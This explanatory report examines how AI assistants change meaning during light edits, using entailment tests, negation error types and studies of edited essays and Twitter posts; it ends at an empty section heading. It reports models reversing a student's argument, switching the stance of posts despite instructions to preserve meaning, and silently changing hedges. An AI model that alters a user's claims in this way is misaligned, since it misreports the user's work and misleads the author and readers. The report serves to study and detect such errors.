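# Detecting changes of meaning that AI assistants introduce in light editing

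## What a light edit is and how it can reverse a sentence

People often ask an AI assistant to fix the grammar or smooth the wording of something they have written, and they expect its claims to stay the same. A revision meant to improve the wording and leave every claim unchanged is a light edit. The text before the revision is the source, and the text after it is the edited text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece after training on a great deal of human writing. Their edits nearly always read well but sometimes change the meaning. An edit can drop a "not", turn "may" into "will" or swap the two sides of a comparison, and the new sentence will read as smoothly as those around it, so a writer who checks only whether the edited text reads well will have no reason to question it.

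### A grammar edit that reversed its sentence

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, print a real case. As part of a study of how models revise student essays, they had a Claude Haiku model, made by the company Anthropic, edit the grammar of an opinion piece about self-driving cars. These are the lines that matter:

| | Source | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
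| Transition period | "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" |
| Reason | "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" | "America is not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently" |

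The edit reverses the student's reason by changing the order of the nouns around "outweigh". The student claims that the advantages do not outweigh the disadvantages, while the edited text claims that the disadvantages do not outweigh the advantages. Strictly, both could be true if the two sides weighed exactly the same, but hardly anyone writes "do not outweigh" to report a tie. People ordinarily use the phrase to mean that the other side is heavier, so the edit turns the student's argument against self-driving cars into one in favour of them.

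The edit reversed the sentence's meaning by swapping the positions of the two nouns while leaving the "not" in place. The new words themselves are fair substitutes, "benefits" for "perks" and "drawbacks" for "cons". A human editor who preferred to mention the drawbacks first would have had to delete the "not" and write that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

The edit also changed the conclusion, which the student had qualified with "perhaps" and the edited text states as fact. It added an "until" clause that mentions truly reaping the cars' advantages, so the student's doubt about whether America is ready became a statement of what must happen first. The tension of the transition period, which was only "lingering" in the source, now ends when production costs fall.

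The model may have added some of this material in response to an expert's comments. In the main part of the study, the models received written comments along with each draft, but the printed example does not show whether that was true of this edit. Comments could explain the new clauses about cost and efficiency. They are unlikely to explain the reversal, since no sensible expert would ask for a reason that undercuts the conclusion.

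The word "since" presents the first half of the sentence as the reason for the second. In the source, the advantages are not worth the disadvantages, so perhaps the country should wait. In the edited text, the disadvantages do not outweigh the advantages, so the country is definitely not ready. The edit makes the conclusion firmer, but the reason given now counts against it.

This incoherence helps anyone checking the text, because an attentive reader could notice it without seeing the source. If the model had also dropped the "not" from "not ready", the passage would have been consistent but reversed in meaning, and only a comparison with the source would have revealed the change.

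### What people ask for when they ask for an edit

People often ask AI assistants to work on existing text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing is among the three most common topics of conversation with ChatGPT, and the most common in work-related use. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about two-thirds of the writing messages ask the system to modify text that the user supplied, although that share includes translation and summaries as well as editing.

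It is harder to say how much those users want changed, because the verbs they use are imprecise. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) grouped students' requests to refine, polish and proofread under a single type, "Proofreading". A later study of student messages, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), defines rewording as recasting a passage in a different register, tone or length "while preserving meaning". But in one of its examples, a student asked ChatGPT to reword a text by adding details of what $11,000 had paid for, which would be new claims.

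Professional editors use these words more strictly, and proofreading is the narrowest service. *Proofreading versus Copyediting* (2015), a CMOS Shop Talk blog post from the publishers of *The Chicago Manual of Style*, describes proofreading as a rather mechanical check that the typeset page matches the final copy. A checklist from the British Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) allows proofreaders to make essential corrections and "minor changes for sense", but not to rephrase for flow. Proofreading therefore preserves a text's claims mainly because it leaves most of the words unchanged.

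A copyeditor goes further, correcting grammar, logic and consistency, and "might rewrite", as CMOS Shop Talk puts it. A professional duty protects the author's claims. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* tells editors to strive in all cases to make changes "without altering intended meaning". When copyeditors cannot tell what the author meant, they ask. The Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide* includes such queries in light, medium and heavy copyediting, and UC San Diego Extended Studies' *What Is Copyediting and How Does It Differ from Proofreading* likewise has the editor query the author about anything confusing.

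"Polish" has no comparable definition. It can mean fixing commas or rebuilding every sentence, and the person asking may not have decided which. OpenAI's *Improve Your Papers Without Losing Your Voice* suggests that students ask for both "a light edit" and "a deeper revision" and compare them, which at least makes the choice explicit. Paraphrasing is the heaviest of these requests because its purpose is to replace the wording, but by definition it keeps the meaning the same.

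The request that changes the most words can also be the one that most clearly asks the model to preserve meaning. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), a study of how editing affects the clues to a writer's first language, uses two prompts that show this. The paraphrase prompt tells the model to preserve meaning and tone and to add no new information. The grammar prompt tells it to improve the English, fix the errors and return "only the corrected text, with no explanation". It does not mention meaning, which most people would presumably think too obvious to say. A copyeditor would ask about an unclear sentence, but the grammar prompt doesn't let the model do so.

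The self-driving-car edit came from a similar prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues describe their grammar condition as fixing surface errors without changing content, but the instruction they list is only to revise the essay for grammar, with no explicit requirement to keep its claims. That omission could partly excuse a change of meaning in a paraphrase-like polish, but it does little to excuse one in a grammar edit, because the student's comparison contained no grammatical error to correct.

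### The parts of a claim that an edit can disturb

Describing exactly what went wrong in an edit requires a few terms from linguistics. A proposition is what a sentence claims, apart from its wording. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat fled, with the dog chasing it" are worded differently, but both express the proposition that the dog chased the cat. "The cat chased the dog" uses the same words as the first sentence but expresses a different proposition.

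A meaning change is any difference between the propositions in the source and the edited text, including a difference in their strength or scope. A meaning inversion is the severe kind, in which the edited text means the opposite of the source or reverses a relation in it. Swapping "perks" and "cons" around "do not outweigh" was an inversion, while deleting "perhaps" was a meaning change but not an inversion. Many cases are less clear and need more formal tests of whether the meaning is the same.

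A negation denies a proposition, as in "The valve is not open". English also negates with "never", "without", "fails to" and prefixes such as "un-", so an edit can remove a negation without touching the word "not". An edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning and leave its negations in place. The self-driving-car passage has two "nots" both before and after the edit, so a checker that only counted them would report no problem.

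Modality marks a claim as possible, necessary, permitted or required. Changing "may" to "must" in "Visitors may sign the register" turns permission into a requirement. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "perhaps" or "suggests", that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. Modality and hedging overlap, since "may" can express either permission or doubt.

A light edit can add hedges as well as remove them. Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce several grammar edits by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, including one of a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that road tests are "proving" that the hassle "creates" more danger than the convenience is worth. In the edited text, the tests "suggest" that it "may create" more danger. Later in the essay, cars that "will be" more of a hindrance than a help become cars that "are likely to be" one, and only "in the near term". A teacher might well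 prefer the cautious version, but it makes a different claim from the student's, and the student didn't ask for that change.

Quantifiers are words for how many or how much, such as "all", "most", "some" and "none". Another gpt-5-mini edit changed a student's claim that distracted driving was the main cause of "these incidents" to a claim about "many of these incidents". The same edit turned "upwards of 33,000" deaths a year into "roughly 33,000", which allows the true number to be below 33,000.

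Scope is the part of a sentence that a word such as "not", "all" or "only" applies to. In "The trial did not show that the drug is safe", the "not" applies to "show", so the trial may have been too small to settle the matter. In "The trial showed that the drug is not safe", it applies to "safe", which means the trial found a danger. An editor trying to make the first sentence more direct could easily turn it into the second.

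### Why any word can change

A language model generates its answer as a series of tokens, short units of text that are often whole words. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the instruction, the source and everything it has generated so far. The system picks one token and repeats the step. When someone pastes in an essay and asks for a corrected version, the model usually generates the whole essay again, so even the sentences that needed no correction stay the same only if the model reproduces them exactly.

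This suggests how the self-driving-car error could have happened. Once the model had generated "since the drawbacks", the rest of the clause had to fit the new opening. The phrase "do not outweigh" was in the source and is grammatical after "the drawbacks", but there it no longer expressed the student's view. This is a guess, because the printed example doesn't show the model's computation.

Regeneration also makes a small risk per sentence add up over a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one in a thousand chance of altering the meaning of each sentence, independently of the others. A text of 300 sentences then has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of containing at least one altered sentence. The writer can't know in advance which sentence it will be.

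A conventional spelling or grammar checker instead marks a stretch of text, proposes a replacement and lets the writer accept or refuse it. The rest of the text stays unchanged, and the writer has a short list of proposals to judge. Some AI assistants can also work this way, by replacing specified passages in a file. Without such a list, the reader has to find the changes. *Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. II* (CMS Notes, 2026), an article for mathematicians, praises ChatGPT's editing but complains that the edited text comes back with "no clues as to what changed and why", and that comparing it with the source sentence by sentence is tedious.

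Separate corrections limit where a change can occur, but they do not guarantee that the change is right. If a student types "The drug is no effective", a tool may propose "not effective" or "now effective", and both are good English. But the student sees the proposal and knows which version is true.

### How far the comparison with translation goes

Machine translation researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A translation can be fluent and still misstate the original, so evaluators judge fluency separately from adequacy, which is how fully a translation or rewrite keeps the meaning of its source. Researchers have also studied what happens when people correct machine output, including which mistakes they overlook. Much of this work applies to light editing, which also produces fluent text that can be compared with its source.

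Unlike a light edit, translation involves two languages, so nearly every word has to change and a difference in wording alone doesn't point to an error. Most words should survive a light edit, so the checker can examine each one that didn't, which should make edits easier to check than translations. Some translation errors also come from mismatches between languages, for instance in how they express negation or obligation, and don't arise when both texts are in English.

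A light edit is also often checked by the person who wrote the original text and knows what it was supposed to mean, whereas someone checking a translation usually did not write the source and has only the two texts to go by. Knowing the intended meaning helps with an ambiguous sentence, but it may also lead the author to read that meaning into the edited text and miss the change. Detection rates from translation studies could therefore be too low or too high for authors who check edits to their own work.

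Finally, a translator normally treats the source as the standard, but someone who asks for a light edit has conceded that the source contains mistakes. The checker must therefore tell a repaired mistake from an altered claim. A reviewer who finds "no effective" in the source and "now effective" in the edited text may suspect that the edit reversed the meaning, but without surrounding context, only the author can confirm it.

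## Deciding which changes count as changes of meaning

*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of schemes for labelling edits, cites taxonomies going back to 1981 that separate meaning-preserving revisions from meaning-changing ones. It also finds that the definitions vary in quality, since some categories, such as "copy-editing", are too broad and the examples are patchy. Two people labelling the same edit could therefore disagree because they understand the labels differently. Entailment gives them narrower questions to answer, such as whether the edited sentence must be true if the original is.

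### The two-way entailment test

One sentence entails another when the second must be true if the first is. "The dog chased the cat round the garden" entails "The dog chased the cat", but the second doesn't entail the first, because the chase could have happened indoors. Two sentences that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) treats paraphrase as this two-way entailment.

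To test a light edit, an annotator supposes that the source is true and asks whether the edited text must be true as well, then asks the same question in the other direction. There are five possible results:

- If each text entails the other, the edit kept the meaning.
- If only the edited text entails the source, the edit strengthened the claim. The writer now vouches for everything in the source and something more.
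- If only the source entails the edited text, the edit weakened the claim.
- If the two texts cannot both be true, the edit contradicted the source.
- If neither entails the other but both could be true, the edit replaced the claim with a different one.

| Change | Source | Edited text | Result | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The rules forbid smoking | The rules prohibit smoking | Kept | None |
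| Lost "not" | The valve is not open | The valve is open | Contradicted | Believes the opposite |
| Antonym swap | Sales rose in May | Sales fell in May | Contradicted | Believes the opposite |
| "must not" to "need not" | Patients must not fast | Patients need not fast | Weakened | Takes a ban for a choice |
| "may" to "will" | The pills may cause drowsiness | The pills will cause drowsiness | Strengthened | Takes a risk for a certainty |
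| "some" to "all" | Some patients recovered | All patients recovered | Strengthened | Overlooks the patients who may not have recovered |
| "not all" to "none" | Not all patients recovered | None of the patients recovered | Strengthened | Thinks the treatment always failed |
| "not uncommon" to "common" | Headaches are not uncommon | Headaches are common | Strengthened | Expects headaches somewhat more |
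| Lost "unless" | The ticket is invalid unless you stamp it | The ticket is invalid | Strengthened | Thinks that stamping it won't help |
| Lost "alleged" | Police arrested an alleged thief | Police arrested a thief | Replaced | Takes an accusation for a fact |

The result gives the direction of a change but not how much it matters. For example, an edit might change "patients must not fast" to "patients need not fast". "Must not" entails "need not", because rules that forbid fasting don't require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) includes a diagram of this relation. Logically, the edit only weakens the instruction, but a patient for whom fasting is dangerous might now skip breakfast.

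The edit to "not uncommon" is a smaller change, and whether it alters the meaning is more disputed. On the traditional view, someone who is not unhappy may be neither happy nor unhappy, and something that is not uncommon may likewise be neither common nor uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival view, on which "unhappy" literally means "not happy" and the weaker sense of "not unhappy" comes from how people use the phrase. By analogy, the edit in the table would then keep the literal claim and change only what readers infer from it.

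The quantifier rows follow *The Traditional Square of Opposition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where "No S is P" entails "Some S is not P". So "none recovered" is technically a stronger version of "not all recovered". To a patient's family, however, "not all" suggests that some people recovered, and they would lose that hope if an edit changed it to "none".

Annotators should judge the whole sentence, because the same small edit can have opposite effects in different sentences. Deleting a modifier usually weakens a claim, as when "The drug has serious side effects" becomes "The drug has side effects". After a negation, the same deletion strengthens the claim, as when "The drug has no serious side effects" becomes "The drug has no side effects". *An extended model of natural logic*, by MacCartney and Manning, gives rules for working out the effect of each edit and of several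 edits combined. Two reversals can cancel out. Changing "not safe" to "unsafe" removes "not" and adds "un-", and an annotator who counted these as two errors would be marking a harmless rewording.

### Where the test strains

The self-driving-car essay is an awkward case for strict logic. The student's reason and the edited one are both true if the perks and cons are equal. If the cons outweigh the perks, only the student's reason is true, and if the perks outweigh the cons, only the edited one is. Neither entails the other, so under strict logic the edit counts as "replaced", the same label two unrelated claims would get, even though it reversed the student's argument.

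MacCartney and Manning call this relation "cover", which holds between two sentences when at least one must be true and both can be. Their model distinguishes cover from independence, where knowing whether one sentence is true doesn't help determine whether the other is. The common three-way labelling of entailment, contradiction and neither puts both relations under "neither", so software that relies on it may treat a reversed comparison as a mere difference.

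The correct reordering, "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits", also fails the strict test. It counts as strengthened because it rules out a tie, though few students would object to it.

In other cases, logical equivalence is too lenient a test. "The minister resigned and the police opened an inquiry" is logically equivalent to "The police opened an inquiry and the minister resigned", because "and" alone doesn't specify order. But most readers will assume that the events happened in the order given, and will draw different conclusions from the two sentences about why the minister left.

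The remedy is to also ask how people ordinarily read the text. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis define textual entailment loosely, as what a person who reads and trusts one text "would most likely infer" from it. On the ordinary reading of "do not outweigh", the assistant's edit contradicts the source, and the correct reordering keeps its meaning. Annotators can record both the strict and ordinary results and use the ordinary one when they differ. The strict result is still useful because it helps explain why two annotators disagreed.

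Asking people whether two sentences mean the same thing is not a good substitute for checking whether each entails the other. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports a study in which annotators judged sentence pairs separately for paraphrase and for entailment, using a fairly relaxed definition of paraphrase. Of the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, only 64 percent entailed each other. In 28 percent, only one sentence entailed the other, and in 8 percent neither did. One accepted pair equated having a higher chance of getting something with getting it, and agreement that this was a paraphrase was 80 percent. None of the accepted pairs was a contradiction, so asking whether sentences mean the same thing seems to catch outright reversals but miss many changes of strength.

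### How a negation goes wrong

Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, examined negation in 17 translation directions and described four types of error. One type is omission, in which the translation drops the negation. For example, a Turkish sentence warned people who can't take heat from voters not to run for office, but in the English output such people were candidates. A light edit makes the same error when it drops a "not".

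A reversal gives the sentence the opposite meaning, often in a less obvious way. In a Lithuanian news story, the lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asked for a not-guilty verdict to be overturned. In the English output, the lawyer wanted the conviction lifted, although nobody had been convicted.

In a scope error, the negation applies to the wrong part of the sentence. In a mild example from Hossain and colleagues, "The reason is not the Last Judgment" became "The last judgment is not the reason". Both versions deny that the Last Judgment is the reason, so they differ mostly in emphasis. The earlier drug-trial example, where the "not" moved from "show" to "safe", is a clearer case.

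The remaining type keeps the negation but changes what is negated. A German sentence saying that no personal details were exchanged was translated as "There was no exchange of personnel". An assistant could make a similar mistake by changing "no significant difference" to "no important difference" in a scientific paper, where "significant" is a statistical term.

These types overlap because a reversal is defined by its result and a scope error by its cause. The self-driving-car edit was a reversal caused by swapping nouns, and Hossain and colleagues attribute scope errors to this same kind of confusion over which phrase plays which role. Annotators can avoid arguing about the label by separately recording the effect, which determines how serious the error is, and the cause, which is useful to whoever improves the checks.

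*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) used a different scheme, with a helpful category for negations whose meaning is kept in other words, as when "did not remember" becomes "forgot". In that study, dropped negations were the main error in three of four translation directions, while misplaced ones accounted for less than 1 percent of cases in every direction. Those figures describe translation systems from 2021 and are weak evidence of how today's assistants edit English.

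### Adapting severities from translation to editing

A single quality score can conflate a translation's adequacy with its fluency. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) uses a 0–100 scale on which a translation that conveys the overall meaning but contains typos or grammatical errors scores 51–69, and one that closely preserves the meaning scores 70–90. Almost every light edit is fluent, so a rater impressed by the prose could easily give a high score to an edit that reversed the meaning of one sentence.

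In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for the human evaluation of translations, an annotator marks the span of each error, meaning the exact words involved, and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity, usually minor or major. Marking spans works well for light editing because the author can see which words to check. However, under one common weighting, a major error counts as much as five minor ones, so five slightly softened adjectives would count the same as one lost "not". It is better to report the number of errors at each severity than a weighted total.

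WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same data. For the 2021 task, Specia and colleagues defined the most serious translation errors, which they called critical errors, as deviations in meaning that mislead and may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial implications. A system can make such an error by mistranslating, adding or omitting something. WMT kept this definition for the 2022 task. The 2021 categories were toxicity (hate, violence or profanity), health or safety risks, named entities, sentiment or negation, and numbers, dates or units. Three professional translators labelled each sentence, and a sentence counted as having a critical error if at least two found one.

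Those translators' instructions, Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, include useful borderline cases. Under them, changing "possibly" to "with certainty" is a critical error, but changing "I never said this" to "I did not say this" or "strongly recommend" to "recommend" is not. Changing a meeting time from 8am to 8pm is also critical, but changing 0 Celsius to 32 Fahrenheit is acceptable because the temperature is the same.

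Later versions use different criteria. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) gives language models several prompts for finding critical errors. One includes negation or polarity that is "materially strengthened/weakened", and another lists any "modal strength change", so even a change from "should" to "must" could count. One prompt also has the model answer that there is no critical error if it is uncertain. That may suit a filter for large volumes of translation, but a doubtful light edit should go to the author, who can quickly say whether the meaning has changed.

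Some of the translation rules need changing for editing. Under Specia's guidelines, deleting a swear word is a critical error. That deletion would be serious in a witness statement, but someone who asks an assistant to polish an angry email may want it. Other rules carry over. A translation is not at fault for repeating the source's advice that it is safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night. In the same way, a light edit keeps the meaning when it leaves a wrong date alone. Silently correcting the date changes the meaning, and the author needs to know about the correction even though they may be grateful for it.

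With those adjustments, annotators could use four levels:

| Severity | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | A careful reader would believe the same things | "They was late" to "They were late" |
| Minor | Strength or detail changes, but the reader would draw the same conclusion | "strongly recommend" to "recommend" |
| Major | The reader would believe something important that the source does not support | "Some patients recovered" to "All patients recovered" |
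| Critical | The edit inverts a claim, or could mislead the reader about safety, law, money or someone's reputation | "must not fast" to "need not fast" |

A change from "possibly" to "certainly" is major on this scale, or critical if the stakes are high enough. This makes the scale more lenient than the WMT rule. The scale also leaves out how hard an error is to notice. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a dataset of English–German translations with planted errors, has separate ratings from 1 to 5 for severity and obviousness. Separate ratings would be useful for edits too, because the worst errors are severe ones that nobody would spot.

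### Disagreement over hedges

Annotators will agree on some of these judgments more than others. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two texts expressed greater certainty. Agreement was low, which they attributed to the subjectivity of the question. Whether "suggests" is weaker than "indicates", for example, depends on the reader and perhaps on the field. Agreement about lost negations is presumably much better, because a question like "Is the valve open?" has a definite answer in both the original and the edited text.

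Researchers also disagree about whether certainty is part of meaning. Belem and colleagues compare the claim that the evidence suggests X "may cause" Y with the claim that X causes Y. They describe the two as having the same semantic meaning but different certainty. Under the entailment test, the second claim is stronger, so an edit from one to the other changes the meaning. A study that follows Belem and colleagues could therefore report that an assistant preserved the meaning of nearly every sentence, while a study that applies the entailment test to the same edits could report many changes.

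A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the definition behind it. Suppose three annotators check 200 edited sentences. All three find the same two inversions. At least one finds a change of certainty in 30 other sentences, but a majority finds one in only eight of those. The rate of meaning change is 1 percent if only inversions count, 5 percent if certainty changes need a majority, and 16 percent if one annotator's opinion is enough. A useful report would give inversions and certainty changes separately, state how many annotators had to agree, and measure their agreement for each type of change. Otherwise, overall agreement could be high mostly because many sentences had no change to find.

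Annotators can resolve some of these disagreements through discussion, for instance when one of them missed a word, but they should not force a consensus about hedges. If careful readers disagree about whether changing "likely" to "probably" strengthened the claim, the author's readers will disagree too, so the split vote fairly describes the edit.

### The objection that every rewrite changes the meaning

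A more basic objection is that every edit changes the meaning. Alpert (2026) argues this in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay. According to Alpert, a rewrite loses information if whoever does it lacks a detailed understanding of what the author wanted to convey. Wording and structure also determine which ideas stand out. Alpert would rather read a colleague's own thoughts than a more polished version of them.

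Alpert is right that the entailment test misses some changes of meaning. "The bridge is safe, but old" and "The bridge is old, but safe" are true in the same circumstances, yet an engineer might write one to request an inspection and the other to decline it. An assistant that has only the text may not know which the engineer intended. Alpert's objection is weaker for the lightest edits. Correcting "They was late" loses no information about who was late, and Alpert's policy allows AI for proofreading.

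In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy observe that linguists accept approximate equivalence, even though the strict logical definition of a paraphrase requires identical meaning. They add that approximate equivalence is hard to define. This makes it difficult to set one standard for all texts, but a checker can set a tolerance for each use instead. For a casual email, it may be enough to protect names, numbers and negations. A student essay needs its hedges protected as well, because the teacher is assessing the student's judgment. In a contract, even a synonym can matter if the original word has a defined legal meaning, so the checker may need to reject any change of wording that the lawyer hasn't approved.

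The person responsible for the text should decide how much change in meaning to tolerate before anyone checks the edit. Otherwise each annotator will apply their own standard and be tempted to excuse a change because the new sentence sounds better. The tolerance also needs a limit for the whole document. If an edit slightly softens forty claims in a report, every sentence may pass, but the report will be noticeably more tentative than the original. Counting how many tolerated changes strengthen a claim and how many weaken one would reveal this shift.

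## How often light edits change what a text says

Several studies measure how AI editing affects meaning, but hardly any count changed claims. Some measure how far editing shifts a numerical representation of a text's content. Others use software to score which side of a debate a text supports, or ask readers what they infer about the writer. These measurements can't be converted into one another, and most come from heavier rewriting than a grammar check.

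### Grammar edits to 86 student essays

The study that produced the self-driving-car reversal comes closest to measuring light edits. Abdulhai and colleagues used an existing collection of opinion pieces about self-driving cars. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote one and revised it after receiving written comments from an expert. Their revisions therefore show what people do without an assistant.

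The researchers gave the first drafts to three models: gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using five different instructions, they asked for a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion of its ideas. They ran the models both with and without the expert's comments.

The researchers compared the drafts by computing an embedding of each one, which is a list of numbers that a model derives from a text. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, so each essay can be treated as a point in a space, and an edit moves the point. The students' own revisions moved the points short distances in various directions. The models' general revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays.

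The shifts for grammar edits are far smaller. Without the expert's comments, they were 0.010 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.012 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.013 for gpt-5-mini. The table compares the figures for two of these models with those for "minimal" edits. The researchers used two embedding models, Gemini and MiniLM, and only figures from the same embedding model are comparable.

| Instruction | Embedding model | Expert comments | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-5-mini |
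|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Gemini | No | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Grammar | Gemini | Yes | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Grammar | MiniLM | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Minimal | MiniLM | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |

On the MiniLM figures, a "minimal" edit moved an essay about five times as far as a grammar edit with gpt-5-mini and nine times as far with gemini-2.5-flash. The difference is due to the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this condition as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction in their appendix is to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which a model could follow by rewriting every sentence.

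A second measure also suggests that the models' "minimal" edits were really rewrites. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often two texts use each word, and is zero when the frequencies match. The students' own revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3, whereas the models' "minimal" edits with expert comments averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. The "minimal" results are therefore evidence about rewriting, and only weak evidence about light edits.

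Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift caused by a grammar edit. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given them and asked to revise for grammar had two conflicting tasks. The figures without comments are the relevant ones for someone who pastes in an essay and asks only for a grammar check.

### Whether the figures support the paper's wording

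Abdulhai and colleagues write in their abstract that even when they asked for grammar edits only, the models changed the text in a way that "significantly alters its semantic meaning". The evidence that models change the meaning is strong for general revisions but weak for grammar edits.

The study's human comparison is hard to interpret. The plots print a shift for each model but not for the students, whose panel is labeled only "Human Reference", so the reader has to compare them by eye. The students were also revising their arguments in response to comments. A grammar edit should change an essay less than that, so a shift smaller than the students' would not show that the edit preserved the meaning. A professional copyeditor's corrections to the same 86 drafts would be a better baseline, but the study does not include any.

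A bigger difficulty is that a shift in embedding space doesn't measure how many claims changed, because an embedding also reflects vocabulary, tone and topic. Replacing "cars" with "automobiles" throughout an essay would shift its embedding without changing the student's argument, while deleting one "not" might barely shift it. An average shift of 0.012 could mean that a model rephrased all 86 essays slightly and harmlessly, or that it left most of them alone and changed the argument in a few. The reversed sentence about drawbacks and benefits came from a Claude Haiku model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest shift of the three models.

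*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows that these distances can mislead. In an initial comparison, reversing a sentence moved its embedding less than faithfully restating it in 180 of 180 cases. The reversals had kept most of the original words, while the restatements had kept few. When the researchers matched the pairs for word overlap, the reversals usually moved the embedding more. The raw shift therefore depends heavily on how many words an edit replaces, and a light edit replaces few even when it reverses a claim.

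Abdulhai and colleagues also write that the models were "frequently changing the human user's conclusion", including in grammar and minimal edits. They give examples but no count, so their paper doesn't show how often this happens.

The paper counts the positions essays take in a separate experiment, but not for light edits. In that experiment, 100 people in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to gpt-4o-mini. Essays by heavy users of the model were neutral 68.9 percent more often than essays by people without access. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, and 28 of the 55 had it generate less than 40 percent of their text. Those who let it write more may have cared less about the question to begin with.

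### Posts that changed sides

Social media posts provide a more direct measure because many take a clear side. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models edit Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Eight of the models have downloadable weights, and the ninth is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, released in mid-2026. Each model received a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning", along with a request to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version.

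The researchers, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Their software compared the post's embedding with the average embedding for each side, calculated from posts that people had labelled. This is still an embedding method, but it specifically measures the writer's position.

All nine models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's gemma-3-12b-it, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. A separate experiment, in which the models drafted posts from short arguments, gave similar results on topics such as gun control and the death penalty.

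These shifts would be hard to predict by asking a model for its opinion. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift other people's posts against it.

The main analysis leaves out posts that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because a user would be unlikely to share them. These posts are the most likely to contain a meaning inversion. An appendix reports how common they were, and the table gives the percentage for two of the models.

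| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it, for to against | gemma-3-12b-it, against to for | gpt-5.6-luna, for to against | gpt-5.6-luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

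The simple average of the twelve rates is 15.9 percent for gemma-3-12b-it and 4.7 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. The newer model, gpt-5.6-luna, still switched the stance of nearly one in five posts that opposed feminism, despite the instruction to keep their meaning.

Some of the switches are unmistakable. One post mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". A Ministral model, from the French company Mistral, turned it into a report of new research on thinning Arctic ice that ended with "#ClimateAction". Another post asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family turned this into praise for her experience and resilience.

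Both originals were scornful, and the models replaced the scorn with enthusiasm. This kind of change is much more likely when someone asks a model to make a post more engaging than when they ask it to fix the commas in a report.

The scoring software may also have inflated the rates. It correctly classified 87 percent of the original Twitter posts overall but only 82 percent of those on feminism, where the most posts switched sides. Tsirtsis and colleagues edited only posts that the software had classified correctly, so any mistakes would be in the edited versions and would look like changes of side. A more cheerful tone might also raise the score of a post whose position had not changed. People would need to read a sample of the switched posts to find out how many really argue the opposite.

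The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), is worded more strongly than the paper. It says that models "consistently changed the direction of social media posts", which could suggest that most posts switched sides. The paper's main result concerns posts that stayed on the same side but became more or less emphatic.

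Small shifts could still matter if enough people used the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a social network in which 60 percent of users edited their posts with gemma-3-12b-it. Over time, the change in average opinion on abortion grew to as much as 8.9 times the average change from a single round of edits. The result depends on the assumption that people average their views with those of their neighbours, so it is better evidence of a possible mechanism than of the size of any real effect.

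### How edited opinions look to readers

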